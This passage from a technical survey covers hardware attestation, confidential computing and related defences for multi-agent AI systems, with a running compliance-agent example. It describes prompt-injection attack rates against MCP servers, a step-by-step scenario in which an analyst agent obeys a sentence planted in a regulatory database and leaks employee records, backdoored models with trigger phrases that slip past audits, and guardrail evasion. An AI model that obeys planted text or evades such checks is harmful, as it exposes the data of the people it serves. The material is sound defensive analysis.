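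2. When a user first connects, they send a nonce. The chip signs a report that contains the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a new public key. The user checks the report and sets up an encrypted connection with that key.
3. When an application first runs, Omega measures its code, models, adapters and policy, and keeps the results in protected memory. For each request, it measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the answer. It combines these with the stored measurements and a new nonce in a report that it returns with the answer.

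Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while the input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Repeating all of this for 100 requests would take about 43 minutes. If Omega measures the platform, model and agent once and reuses the results, the total would be about 45 seconds.

For agents inside the CVM, Omega's report comes close to compound attestation, because one trusted platform measures all of them and ties their identities to a particular answer. But the fraud-scoring service is still outside the CVM. Forough and colleagues conclude that Omega depends on external protocols and, in long delegation chains, doesn't fully solve the problems of freshness and of tracing where results came from.

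### Speed, and what the prototype left out

Bodea and colleagues compared Omega with systems that give each agent its own container, ordinary virtual machine or CVM. A container is a lightweight package that shares the host's operating system. The agents used a small language model with 8 billion parameters to carry out tasks on websites.

| One of these per agent | Time to start an agent | Omega's speed on the tasks |
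|---|---|---|
| Container | About 0.03 seconds | 36% slower |
| Ordinary virtual machine | About 6.5 seconds | 7% slower |
| CVM | About 18 seconds | 5–20% faster |

Omega starts an agent in about 0.1 seconds because the CVM and its operating system are already running. It also uses about a tenth of the memory that separate CVMs need. Agents in the same CVM can exchange messages through shared memory, which was three to seven times faster than sending them over a network. These comparisons leave out the time Omega spends on measurements, so the first request to a new application would take noticeably longer than the table shows.

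The benefit should be largest when demand is heavy. In a simulation with 10,000 agents and about a million requests, when each agent had its own CVM, 1% of requests waited more than 38 seconds for an agent to start. Omega cut that delay by a factor of about 20.

The prototype was tested without the privilege-level isolation and without trusted boot, the measured startup in the first stage. This probably matters little for the speed results, since Bodea and colleagues measured a switch between privilege levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and estimate that all the switches together would slow a task by at most 0.03%. It matters much more for security, because the hardware boundary between the agents and the orchestrator did not exist yet, and nobody has shown that it would stop a hostile agent.

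### What the Tamarin proof establishes

Bodea and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to verify Omega's attestation protocol. The model allows any number of users and sessions, and an attacker who can read, change and drop any message on the network.

The first proven property is that if a user accepts the platform's evidence, a genuine Omega instance with that configuration shares an encryption key with the user that the attacker doesn't know. The second is that if the user accepts the report that comes with an answer, a genuine instance computed that answer for that request, using the application, model, data and policy the request called for. In that case, the attacker has also learned neither the request nor the answer.

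The proof assumes that attestation of the CVM and GPU works correctly and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry from which it fetches agents and models. It models platform attestation and agent execution separately, so it doesn't directly cover the step from one to the other. It verifies the protocol but not the programs that implement it, so a bug in the orchestrator could expose the employee records even if the proof is correct.

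### One shared machine or twenty separate ones?

Omega reduces the number of machines an enterprise must trust, but every agent depends on the same monitor and orchestrator. Whether this makes the enterprise safer depends on what its agents have in common.

Suppose 20 agents all read the same employee records. If each agent has its own CVM, and each CVM independently has a 1% chance of a break-in during a year, the chance that the records leak is 18.2%. If the agents share one CVM with the same yearly risk, the chance is 1%. The real difference is probably smaller, since the 20 CVMs would usually run the same operating system and so have the same flaws.

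Now suppose the 20 agents belong to 20 customers, each with its own secrets. An average of 0.2 customers a year lose their data whether the agents share a CVM or run in separate ones. With separate CVMs, the losses usually come one at a time, whereas with a shared CVM there is a 1% chance each year that all 20 customers lose their data at once.

The shared CVM may also be easier to break into. Omega's Linux-based platform and Python orchestrator both handle requests directly from agents that may be hostile. The language-model service processes prompts from several agents, so a flaw there could expose one agent's data to another even if the agents' memory stays separate. If each agent ran in its own CVM, an attacker who controlled one would have to find a way into the others through the network or the host.

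On balance, Omega's design suits a group of agents that work for one enterprise and already share its data. Competing companies would be better off with separate CVMs, at least until someone has tested Omega's internal isolation.

### Tool servers and AttestMCP

Most agents also depend on tool servers that run elsewhere. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in the December 2024 version of the MCP specification itself, rather than in particular servers. A server declares its own capabilities, such as offering tools or data, and nobody verifies them. A server can also send text to the host's language model, which MCP calls sampling, and label that text as if the user had written it. Finally, the specification sets no boundary between servers, so text from one can influence how the model uses another.

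To measure the effect, Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers and compared the results with those from the same tools connected directly to the model.

| Type of attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attacks that spread between servers | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
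| Text sent through sampling | Not possible | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Maloyan and Namiot summarise the effect of MCP as a 23–41% increase in attack success. These figures are percentage points, and the smallest increase in their detailed results is 16.6 points. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are all old by now, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

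Attacks also succeeded more often when the system had more servers. The success rate was 47.8% with a single malicious server and 78.3% when the same agent used five servers, only one of them malicious. The honest servers give the attacker more data to steal and more tools to misuse. When the model was told not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, attacks that spread between servers still succeeded 47.2% of the time, down from 61.3%.

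AttestMCP, Maloyan and Namiot's proposed extension, addresses all three weaknesses. A certificate lists what each server may offer, and a cryptographic code on each message shows which server sent it. The host labels text from sampling with its origin, and data can move between servers only if the user agrees. AttestMCP added a delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a first message and 2.4 milliseconds once the host had stored the certificate.

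AttestMCP uses certificates rather than hardware attestation, despite its name and Forough and colleagues' description of it as TEE-backed. Companies such as Anthropic or Cursor would issue a certificate after checking that the applicant controls a web domain or a software-registry account. The certificate shows who runs a server and what it may offer, but not which software it runs. The enterprise has to trust the companies that issue the certificates, and a certified server can still send harmful text.

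The reported protection may also block more useful work than it appears to. In a separate comparison, asking the user about each transfer between servers reduced the attack success rate to 31.7% and the task completion rate from 94.2% to 87.4%. A strict ban on transfers reduced attack success to 8.7% and task completion to 61.8%. AttestMCP asks the user by default, yet its reported success rate for these attacks is also 8.7%. Either its other protections explain the lower rate, or the final test used the ban, in which case agents would lose about a third of their useful work. The figures also assume that users read every request carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

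Combining the certificate with hardware attestation seems natural, since the certificate would cover the server's permissions and the chip's evidence would cover the server's software. MCP has no standard way to combine them. In *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck*, a June talk promoting confidential computing for agents, Khandavilli (2026) reported that none of the proposals for MCP's July release included an attestation layer. The open-source project attestable-mcp-server offers a mode that refuses servers without attestation, but both the client and the server would have to adopt it.

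### Shared memory and shared ledgers

CAEC lets agents in separate realms, the CVMs of Arm's CCA platform, share memory. Two realms first attest each other and then open a region of memory that only they can access. Forough and colleagues report that sharing data this way takes up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting it and passing it through the hypervisor. When two realms shared one language model, total memory use fell by 17–28%.

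CAEC therefore offers some of Omega's efficiency without putting every agent on one platform. It wouldn't work on AMD's current chips, because each CVM's memory has its own encryption key. Sharing memory is also a security risk, because a compromised agent with write access to the shared region can plant text there for the others to read.

BlockA2A deals with agents from different organisations, which may not trust one another to keep honest records. It combines trusted execution environments (TEEs), which attest to the code that is running, with a blockchain, a shared ledger that no participant can secretly rewrite. The ledger records what agents did, and small programs on it can revoke an agent's permissions. Ordinary attestation lacks both this history and the ability to revoke permissions. BlockA2A doesn't ensure that an entry was true when written, and Forough and colleagues point out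 that it guarantees neither correct execution nor correct content.

### TRACE: a signed record of what one agent ran

In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) took over TRACE, an open specification for hardware-attested records of what an AI agent ran and under which policy. OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing products, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, compares TRACE to a tamper-resistant receipt for an agent's activity.

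The first version, *TRACE v0.1* (2026), includes a sample record for a payments agent on an AMD processor. The record contains the agent's name, the model and a hash of its weights, the CVM's measurement, and a hash of the policy with a note that the system enforced it. It also gives the data's sensitivity, a hash of the list of three tool calls, the verifier's verdict, and a link to a public log entry.

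For compound attestation, the sample covers identity well, and its time of issue helps with freshness. But it has no delegation field, so it can't show that the payments agent was working for another agent or what authority it had received. An auditor would have to collect a record from every agent and work out how the records fit together.

Revocation is harder in this format. Anyone can check a record without contacting its issuer, which makes records easy to use across clouds. But a record checked offline can't show that the agent lost its authority an hour after the record was made, so the relying party needs another way to learn about revocations.

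According to the Linux Foundation, the initial specification focuses on today's agent architectures, and later versions can extend it to multi-agent deployments. The software had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the count indicates interest but is a poor measure of how many companies rely on the software.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure: checks between organisations

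*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a design for agents from different organisations, without hardware backing. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners, so they don't need a common authority. A certificate expires after a set time, and a partner can revoke it earlier.

A calling agent sends a signed report of its current model, tools and system prompt. The receiving organisation compares the report with the configuration that the caller's organisation approved. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against a few rules, including one that stops agents from changing another organisation's records. A signed log records the actions that were allowed.

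Nguyen and Husain tested the design by simulating 14 kinds of attack on two organisations, using agents built on five language models. The checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. For the 11 kinds they measured the same way throughout, the share rose from 40% to 80%. The effect varied greatly by kind of attack.

| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with checks |
|---|---|---|
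| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone changes its system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| An attacker repeats an old request | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation orders a change to another's records | 15% | 71% |
| Planted text misleads the agent | 51% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

The checks detect an unapproved configuration but do almost nothing against planted text, which can mislead an agent running exactly as approved. The last attack looks the same as a legitimate task involving two offices, so the system allows it and flags it in the log. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with the checks as without them. A panel of five language models judged whether each attack had been stopped. Four of them were also among the models being tested, although the panel agreed on nearly all votes.

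The weak point is the machine that writes the report. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could report that it is running the approved model while running another. Producing the report inside a CVM would address this, because the chip's evidence would then cover the program that writes it. The simulation also ran all the organisations in one process and attested only the first agent that a request reached, so an attacker who replaced a later agent's model would have escaped the check. Nguyen and Husain say a real deployment should attest the receiving agent at every hop.

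### What a company can use today

As ways to protect a chain of agents, all six proposals are still designs or early software.

| Proposal | Uses hardware attestation? | Current stage |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | Yes | Research prototype, tested without its privilege levels |
| AttestMCP | No | Research prototype that runs on the client side |
| CAEC | Yes | Research system for Arm's newer platform |
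| BlockA2A | Yes, alongside a ledger | Research design |
| TRACE | Yes | Early specification with usable software, for single agents so far |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | No | Simulation, plus an open-source package that the tests did not cover |

Khandavilli lists confidential processors and GPUs as in production, but agent identity, attested tool calls and audit records as only partly built. Uber, for example, gives each agent an identity and issues a new token at every handover, which preserves the link back to the engineer who made the request. But the service that issues these identities doesn't run in a TEE, so its tokens carry no hardware proof. No standard exists yet for combining evidence from different clouds.

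For now, the compliance application can rely on attestation most easily if its chains are short. The enterprise could run the analyst and the retrieval agent in one CVM and check that CVM directly. The release agent, which approves outgoing messages, should run in a second CVM, because a flaw in a shared one could disable it along with the agents it is supposed to restrain. The enterprise could ask the screening vendor for evidence and check it against the enterprise's own standards instead of relying on what the analyst reports. If the vendor passes names to other agents, the enterprise can rely only on the contract, so it should send the vendor only what it is willing to let those agents see.

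## What attestation cannot show about an agent's behaviour

Suppose the enterprise runs the analyst and the retrieval agent in one attested CVM, with ordinary code that limits which addresses they can contact. The evidence identifies the model, the control logic and the rules, but it can't show what the analyst will do, because that depends on text the analyst hasn't read yet.

### Why code identity reveals less about an agent

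Every program's output depends on its input as well as its code. But a payroll program's developers decided in advance what each field can affect, and an unexpected entry in the overtime column can't make the program email a stranger. So someone who has read the attested code knows roughly what the program can do.

The analyst's behaviour is much less constrained. Nobody can read the model's billions of weights as a set of rules, and almost any sentence in a document could lead to any action the harness permits. Forough and colleagues call the language model the agent's control plane, the part that decides which tools to call and which tasks to delegate, and note that data can redirect it without crossing any authentication boundary. Knowing the analyst's exact code therefore narrows down its behaviour little further than knowing its permissions does.

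The gap grows over time because agents keep conversations and retrieved documents. After a month of use, the analyst may have a false "user preference" in its memory, as in one of Trail of Bits' demonstrations, and still produce the same measurement as on its first day.

Measuring the text as well doesn't solve this. Omega already measures the user's input, but a verifier compares measurements with expected values, and there is none for a document that nobody at the enterprise has seen before. A hash can help show afterwards which document the analyst read, but it can't show whether the document was safe to read.

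### A leak with valid signatures throughout

In the compliance application, an editor at the regulatory database company could get hold of employee records as follows.

| Step | What happens | What the checks find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The enterprise verifies the CVM and sends in the records | Correct measurement, nonce and firmware version |
| 2 | The retrieval agent fetches a rule from the database. The editor has added a sentence asking for the employee's name, account number and recent payments in any follow-up query | A valid certificate, and text that really came from the database company |
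| 3 | The analyst obeys and puts these details in its next request to the retrieval agent | Two agents running approved software |
| 4 | The retrieval agent sends the query to the database | An address on the permitted list |
| 5 | The editor reads the details in the database's query log | Nothing, since no check covers the company's staff |
| 6 | The enterprise asks the CVM for fresh evidence | The same measurement as in step 1 |

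Nobody forged a message or changed a program. The cloud operator could never read the records, so the hardware worked as designed. A TRACE record of the run would accurately list the approved model, the enforced policy and a permitted tool call. If the enterprise had also kept the full text of its queries, an investigator could find the leak, but only after the editor had the data.

Code outside the model could have enforced a tighter rule, accepting only rule numbers and dates as queries. This would have prevented most of the damage by keeping the account numbers inside the CVM, but the retrieval agent would have lost free-text search.

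### Four adversaries

Forough and colleagues list four kinds of adversary, from weakest to strongest. Attestation and the memory isolation it reports on help much more against some of them than others.

| Adversary | What attestation and isolation secure | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker, who can only supply text | The operator still can't see data inside the CVM, even when the agent is misled | Whatever the text makes the agent do |
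| Co-tenant, another customer on the same hardware | Better protection against direct reading of memory | Clues from timing and shared hardware |
| Infrastructure operator | Secrecy of records, models and credentials in the CVM, and unaltered code | Refusal of service, old stored data put back in place of new, and anything that leaves the CVM |
| Compromised peer agent | Which software the peer runs, and which messages came from it | Whether the messages are true, and whom the peer relies on |

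Attestation protects best against the operator, who has by far the most control over the machine. It does almost nothing against an outside attacker, who controls nothing and only has to get a sentence in front of the agent. Confidential computing is good value for an enterprise that mainly worries about the cloud company's staff, but one whose agents read public web pages all day should probably spend on tighter permissions first.

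Forough and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals as an example of the risk from co-tenants. This set of flaws let one customer reconstruct another's conversation with a model from data left in shared GPU memory. Protected GPU memory should make this kind of theft harder.

Attestation is useful to an enterprise when a peer agent may be compromised, but it is easy to overrate. Evidence from every agent in a chain can show which code ran at each step, but not that the last agent did what the user originally asked for. The request passes along the chain as ordinary language, so any agent can reword or misunderstand it.

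### Poisoned models and false messages

An attacker may also compromise a model before it is measured. Suppose they tamper with the training data so that the model approves any transaction whose description contains a certain phrase. The provider publishes the hash of the resulting weights, the CVM loads those weights, and the hashes match. If someone later replaced the poisoned weights with clean ones, the hashes would no longer match.

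*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, offers a partial remedy by running safety benchmarks inside a TEE. Users can then verify that the model they are talking to is the one that passed, while the provider's weights and the auditor's test questions stay private. This would catch a model that behaves badly in general, but one that misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase will pass unless the auditor happens to include that phrase. Forough and colleagues recommend records of where a model's training and fine-tuning came from, which help only if the people keeping them are honest and careful.

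An attested peer can send false messages even if its weights aren't poisoned. The screening vendor might run approved software in a CVM while one of its employees deletes a name from the sanctions list that the software consults. The agent would then report "no match" with a valid signature. The vendor's agent could also be misled by planted text or make a mistake. Labelling its messages "attested" probably wouldn't help the analyst judge them, since changing the sender's label made almost no difference in Zhu's experiment.

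### Refusal of service

The cloud operator can still refuse to run a CVM, and chip makers don't promise to prevent this. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's paper on confidential computing for the H100 lists denial of service among the attacks it doesn't cover.

Attestation also adds a way for the system to stop. Suppose the machine and the verifier are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The machine alone would be down for about 9 hours a year. If the analyst can't work without a successful check, the total rises to about 17.5 hours. The enterprise could let the analyst carry on when the verifier doesn't respond, but then anyone able to block the verifier could switch attestation off. For employee records, it is usually better to wait for the verifier.

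### Attesting the code that checks each action

If an agent's code reveals too little about its behaviour, the enterprise could attest the code that supervises the agent. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this for developers who want to keep their agents private. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls. The developer loads an open-source guardrail into a TEE, which measures it, and then loads the private agent under the guardrail's supervision. Each answer comes with a signed document containing the guardrail's measurement and a hash of the question and answer.

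In tests on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, verification caught every attempt to alter the guardrail, the signed document or the answer. The protected version was 34% slower on average. Its server cost about 18 times as much, though the difference was between one cent and 19 cents an hour.

The guardrails were much less reliable than the proofs. One of them, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its alarms were false. Nearly half of the unsafe messages would have passed with a valid proof attached. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail and adjust the agent until it evades detection. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

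Users of this setup must also trust Amazon, the cloud operator, because its hypervisor measures the code. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the evidence covered the program that called the service but not the model that answered.

Omega's policy engine uses fixed rules, as would the enterprise's permission gateway, and this avoids the guesswork of a guardrail model. Attesting such a layer stops the operator from disabling it unnoticed, but someone still has to read the code to check that it enforces the rules. *[Draft/Idea] Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts* (2026), a proposal on an Ethereum developers' forum, points out that a rule-checking program that ignored its rules and allowed everything would produce proofs as valid as a correct program's. The rules also have to cover the right things. The database leak happened even though the address rule was in force and worked as written.

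### AEGIS and behavioural attestation

Another option is to collect evidence of what the agent does. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built a system called AEGIS for supercomputing clusters, where many users share storage and an agent inherits all of its user's access. They are concerned with what they call the hijacked authorised agent, which identity checks and file permissions don't stop because it has valid credentials. AEGIS compares the agent's actions with its authorised job in five steps.

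1. Before the job starts, the user, a template or a language model writes a constraint profile. It lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, how much data it may send and whether it may share data with other agents. AEGIS signs the profile and links it to the job's number, so nobody can swap in a looser one.
2. A collector on each machine records the agent's system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. It watches six kinds, including those for opening a file, connecting to an address and starting a program.
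3. Every second, the collector signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also looks across agents, and raises an alert if one agent writes to a file that another reads soon afterwards.
5. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS slows the job, cuts off its access to files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

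Li and colleagues tested four attacks: a poisoned file in shared storage, instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. The delay was mostly due to the setup, because attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds. Checking the evidence used about 0.04% of processor time at the default setting, but in worst-case tests the monitoring made opening and reading files 24–28% slower.

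Detecting an attack after half a second can be too late. The median amount of data sent out before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes across the attacks. That is very little for a bulk theft, but enough to hold a 256-bit encryption key, which takes 32 bytes.

AEGIS did better than simpler tools on the same four attacks. A network filter for leaked data, a file-auditing tool and a strict sandbox each caught two, and a tool that analysed each agent separately caught none. In a controlled test, switching off any one of AEGIS's four specialised checks, such as its optional list of known attack phrases, made it miss exactly one attack. The checks evidently suit these four attacks, but that is weak evidence about how AEGIS would handle others.

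AEGIS raised no alarms during 42 harmless actions. With such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, even if those actions were typical of normal use.

AEGIS needs more than attestation. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, collector and job scheduler are trustworthy, and that attackers haven't compromised the verifier. A cloud operator who controlled the kernel could feed the collector false information. Running the kernel and collector in a CVM would let hardware evidence cover them. This seems a natural combination, but Li and colleagues didn't test it. A hijacked agent that broke into the CVM's kernel could still blind the collector.

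The constraint profile is the bigger problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that any action the profile doesn't cover isn't a violation, and they recommend human review for sensitive work. AEGIS would probably have missed the database leak, because the analyst needs the records and the retrieval agent needs the database. A limit on outgoing data would help only against a large theft. If the profile allowed 100 kilobytes of queries a day and each record took 200 bytes, the editor could collect 500 records a day without an alert.

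### Reputation, stake and recomputable records

Agents can also trust one another for reasons unrelated to hardware. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) compare six bases for trust: credentials from a third party, the agent's own claims, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Proof includes both hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs of computation. They conclude that none of the six is enough alone, and warn that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment". The table applies their comparison to an honest agent misled by planted text, and adds recomputable records.

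| Basis for trust | What the other party relies on | If planted text misleads the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Ratings from past dealings | The rating may fall later |
| Stake | A deposit that the owner loses for misconduct | The owner may lose the deposit later |
| Recomputable records | Signed records that anyone can check | Others can examine what happened |
| Cryptographic proof | Mathematical proof that a given model produced the answer | The proof is still valid |
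| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | The limits block some harmful actions |

Reputation is useful for choosing partners, since agents that keep falling for planted text will collect bad ratings, but it is a poor defence for valuable secrets. Someone can run a well-behaved agent for a year and cheat once when the reward is large, or invent customers to write good reviews. Even an honest agent with a good record can still be misled by planted text in the next document it reads.

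A stake deters misconduct only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose the fraud-scoring company could sell the employee records for $50,000, and the enterprise could prove one leak in ten. The deposit would have to be more than $500,000, and few small suppliers could afford that. It wouldn't deter the outside attacker, because the company would lose the deposit, but that risk may encourage the company to protect its agents better.

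Recomputable records let anyone check a conclusion without trusting the organisation that published it. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a system built by the author's company, MolTrust. Both sides of a transaction sign a record of it, and the system stores a fingerprint of the records on a public blockchain. A proposed extension would let outsiders check whether a marketplace had followed its own admission rules, using five conditions that must all hold. These include a minimum number of independent participants and a cap on any one participant's voting share, which make it harder to win a vote by inventing members.

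This removes the need to trust whoever does the calculation, but the inputs can still be false. Two colluding agents could both sign a record of a sale that never happened. Kroehl also acknowledges that a single organisation runs the registry for now.

### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds it to specific weights. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and proves that it knows values satisfying all of them. The customer can check the proof in seconds or less and doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

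Producing the proof takes the most computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects figures for several systems, which used different hardware and settings.

| System | What it proves | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| DeepProve | Text from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters | 174 tokens a minute |
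| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step for models of 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |
| Attestable | Inference with Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second |

When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM themselves on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a single layer took 249 times as long as computing it. Running a model on a confidential GPU typically reduces its throughput by between a few per cent and a third.

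The computation needed for proofs is falling quickly, though. *VET Your Agent* (2025) considered proofs too computationally demanding to be practical for large models. Attestable's system, announced in August 2026, needs about a twentieth of zkLLM's time per token for a model more than twice as large, although it ran on a newer GPU. It handles at most 16,000 tokens at a time and rounds some of the model's arithmetic to 8-bit integers. noze adds that Attestable hasn't named its proof system, so outsiders can't yet judge how hard it would be to forge a proof. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) extended proofs to a whole agent in *zkAgent*. They proved a coding assistant's run in about 100 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds.

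Checking only random samples of the calculation takes less computation than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a 7-billion-parameter model's full calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a complete zkLLM proof. A cheating provider may escape any one check, so sampling works best over many requests. If each check had a 1% chance of exposing a dishonest provider, 500 checks would have a 99.3% chance of exposing it.

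Xia and colleagues describe an attack that works even when the proof is complete. The provider picks weights that make a large model do no more work than a small one. The proof is valid, but the customer has paid for a large model and received a small one's answers.

For the compliance application, the more serious limitation is that whoever produces the proof normally sees the data. The enterprise could use a proof to verify that the right model wrote a summary, but the cloud operator could still read the employee records on an ordinary server. In the database leak, the analyst's answers would also have come with valid proofs.

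Smaller proofs may be more useful here. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents exchange proven yes-or-no facts instead of raw records. One agent could prove to the analyst that a payment exceeds the reporting threshold without revealing the amount or the account number. A compromised agent could still write something false, but it couldn't prove a false statement about the data it had committed to. The analyst couldn't paste an account number into a query if it had never received one. But if the payment file contains the wrong amount, the agent can produce a valid proof of a false fact.

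## Who holds the keys, and how they are released, replaced and revoked

The editor in the database leak did not need a key, but someone who steals the right one can read the employee records without misleading any agent. Attestation itself also relies on several keys staying secret.

### The keys in the compliance application

Suppose the analyst and the retrieval agent share one CVM, on a machine with an AMD processor and an Nvidia GPU. In the five-agent version, the release agent has a second such machine and the screening vendor has a third. The reporting agent receives only timestamps, so it runs on an ordinary server. An API credential is a password-like string that a program sends with its requests to a service.

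| Key | Who holds it | What a thief could do | Two agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer root key | AMD, Nvidia | Forge evidence for any machine | 2 | 2 |
| Attestation key | Each processor and GPU | Forge evidence in that chip's name | 2 | 6 |
| Memory key | The processor, one for each CVM | Decrypt copies of that CVM's memory | 1 | 3 |
| Storage key | The CVM, after a key service releases it | Read saved records and conversations | 1 | 3 |
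| Connection key | The CVM | Impersonate the CVM | 1 | 3 |
| Keys that sign images and policies | The enterprise; for screening, the vendor | Get hostile software or rules approved | 2 | 4 |
| API credentials | Each agent, or a gateway acting for it | Use a service in the agent's name | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | | 13 | 29 |

The two-agent version uses four credentials, one each for the email tool, the internal services, the fraud-scoring service and the regulatory database. The larger version adds four more, one each for calling the screening agent, calling the release agent, reading the sanctions list and reading the timestamps. These totals exclude the keys held by the verifier and the key service.

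The number of keys more than doubles because each new machine needs its own set and most new agents need credentials. These keys carry very different risks. A memory key never leaves the processor, but an API credential usually works for anyone with a copy. The fraud-scoring service can't distinguish between a request sent by an attested CVM and one sent from a thief's laptop unless it also requires attestation evidence.

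### Attested key release

Attested key release means giving a workload a secret only after checking the workload's attestation evidence. Suppose the employee records are encrypted on the cloud operator's disks, and a key service holds the storage key. When the CVM starts, it obtains the key in five steps.

1. The CVM generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
2. It gets a nonce from the key service and asks the chip for evidence that covers both the nonce and the new public key.
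3. The key service, or a verifier working for it, checks the evidence and compares it with the release policy for the storage key.
4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the storage key with the CVM's public key and sends the result.
5. The CVM decrypts the storage key and opens the disk.

The evidence has to cover the public key. Otherwise, the operator could forward genuine evidence with its own public key and receive a storage key it could decrypt.

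The key service of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, normally returns a decrypted key as plaintext. When a Nitro Enclave sends an attested request, the service instead encrypts the key with the public key in the attestation evidence. On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, the release policy sets conditions in addition to the ordinary login, according to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*. A thief with a stolen login would therefore also need to run approved software to get the key.

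A careful design ties the evidence to more than a nonce and a public key. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) deals with a service that runs one party's private adapter on another party's private data. Each party checks the service separately, and the evidence contains this hash:

d = SHA512(p, n, K, s, ρ, w, H(L))

Here p is the protocol version, n the nonce, K the connection's public key, s the session number, ρ the role of the party asking, w the workload's name and H(L) a hash of the log of loaded software. The adapter's owner sends the decryption key only if the signature is valid, the platform and the application are both on the owner's approved list, and the hash matches. Including the role prevents anyone from using evidence produced for the client to obtain the owner's key.

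Agents that share a CVM need a further check. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two workloads on the same CVM have the same launch evidence, so either could collect the other's secrets. The company's system, *C8s*, therefore also checks each program's hash and a separate policy for each key. In the compliance application, this could keep the fraud-scoring credential from the analyst, provided the software that tells the two agents apart works correctly.

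### Whoever edits the release policy can get the secret

In the earlier toy example, the approved software produced a final register value of 90. Suppose the release policy's list of accepted values contains only 90, and an administrator who can edit the policy wants the storage key. The administrator writes a short program that prints any key it receives, loads it in a CVM and finds that the register ends at 58. They add 58 to the list and request the key. The chip is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the measurement is on the list, so the key service releases the storage key to the administrator's program.

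On AWS, an administrator with permission to use the key could delete the attestation condition from the policy, and the service would then return plaintext to an ordinary request. Anyone who can edit the policy, or give themselves the right to edit it, can therefore break the secrecy of the records alone. An editor could also give the wrong software access by mistake.

If a second person must approve every change, the editor cannot change the policy alone. Azure also offers a stricter option. According to *KeyReleasePolicy interface*, a reference page for Azure's programming tools, the owner can mark a policy as immutable, after which nobody can change it. But then the enterprise cannot add a patched version of its software or correct a mistake.

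### Where to keep the key

The storage key could be in any of four places, each with a different list of people who could misuse it.

| Arrangement | Who could get or use the key alone | What could cut the agents off |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud operator's key service | The operator, or a policy editor | An outage at the operator |
| A hardware module outside the cloud | The enterprise's key administrators, and the operator if the module obeys all its requests | An outage of the module or the connection to it |
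| A key service inside a TEE | Whoever controls its list of approved software, or someone who breaks the chip | Every copy of the service failing at once |
| A key split among three holders, any two of whom can act | Nobody, if the holders are truly separate | Two holders failing |

The operator's own key service is the easiest to use, but storing the key there partly defeats the purpose of attestation, which the enterprise adopted to avoid trusting the operator with the records. Cloud companies reduce this risk with hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store keys. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* describes a cryptographic proof that a key was created in such a module and stayed there. Attested release requires an exportable key, however, so the key's safety also depends on the release policy and the verifier.

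On Azure, the verifier is normally Microsoft's too. One Microsoft page says customers can't use another, but Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* says the service may accept other verifiers if their results have the right format. An enterprise that wants a separate verifier should test whether the service accepts it before relying on it.

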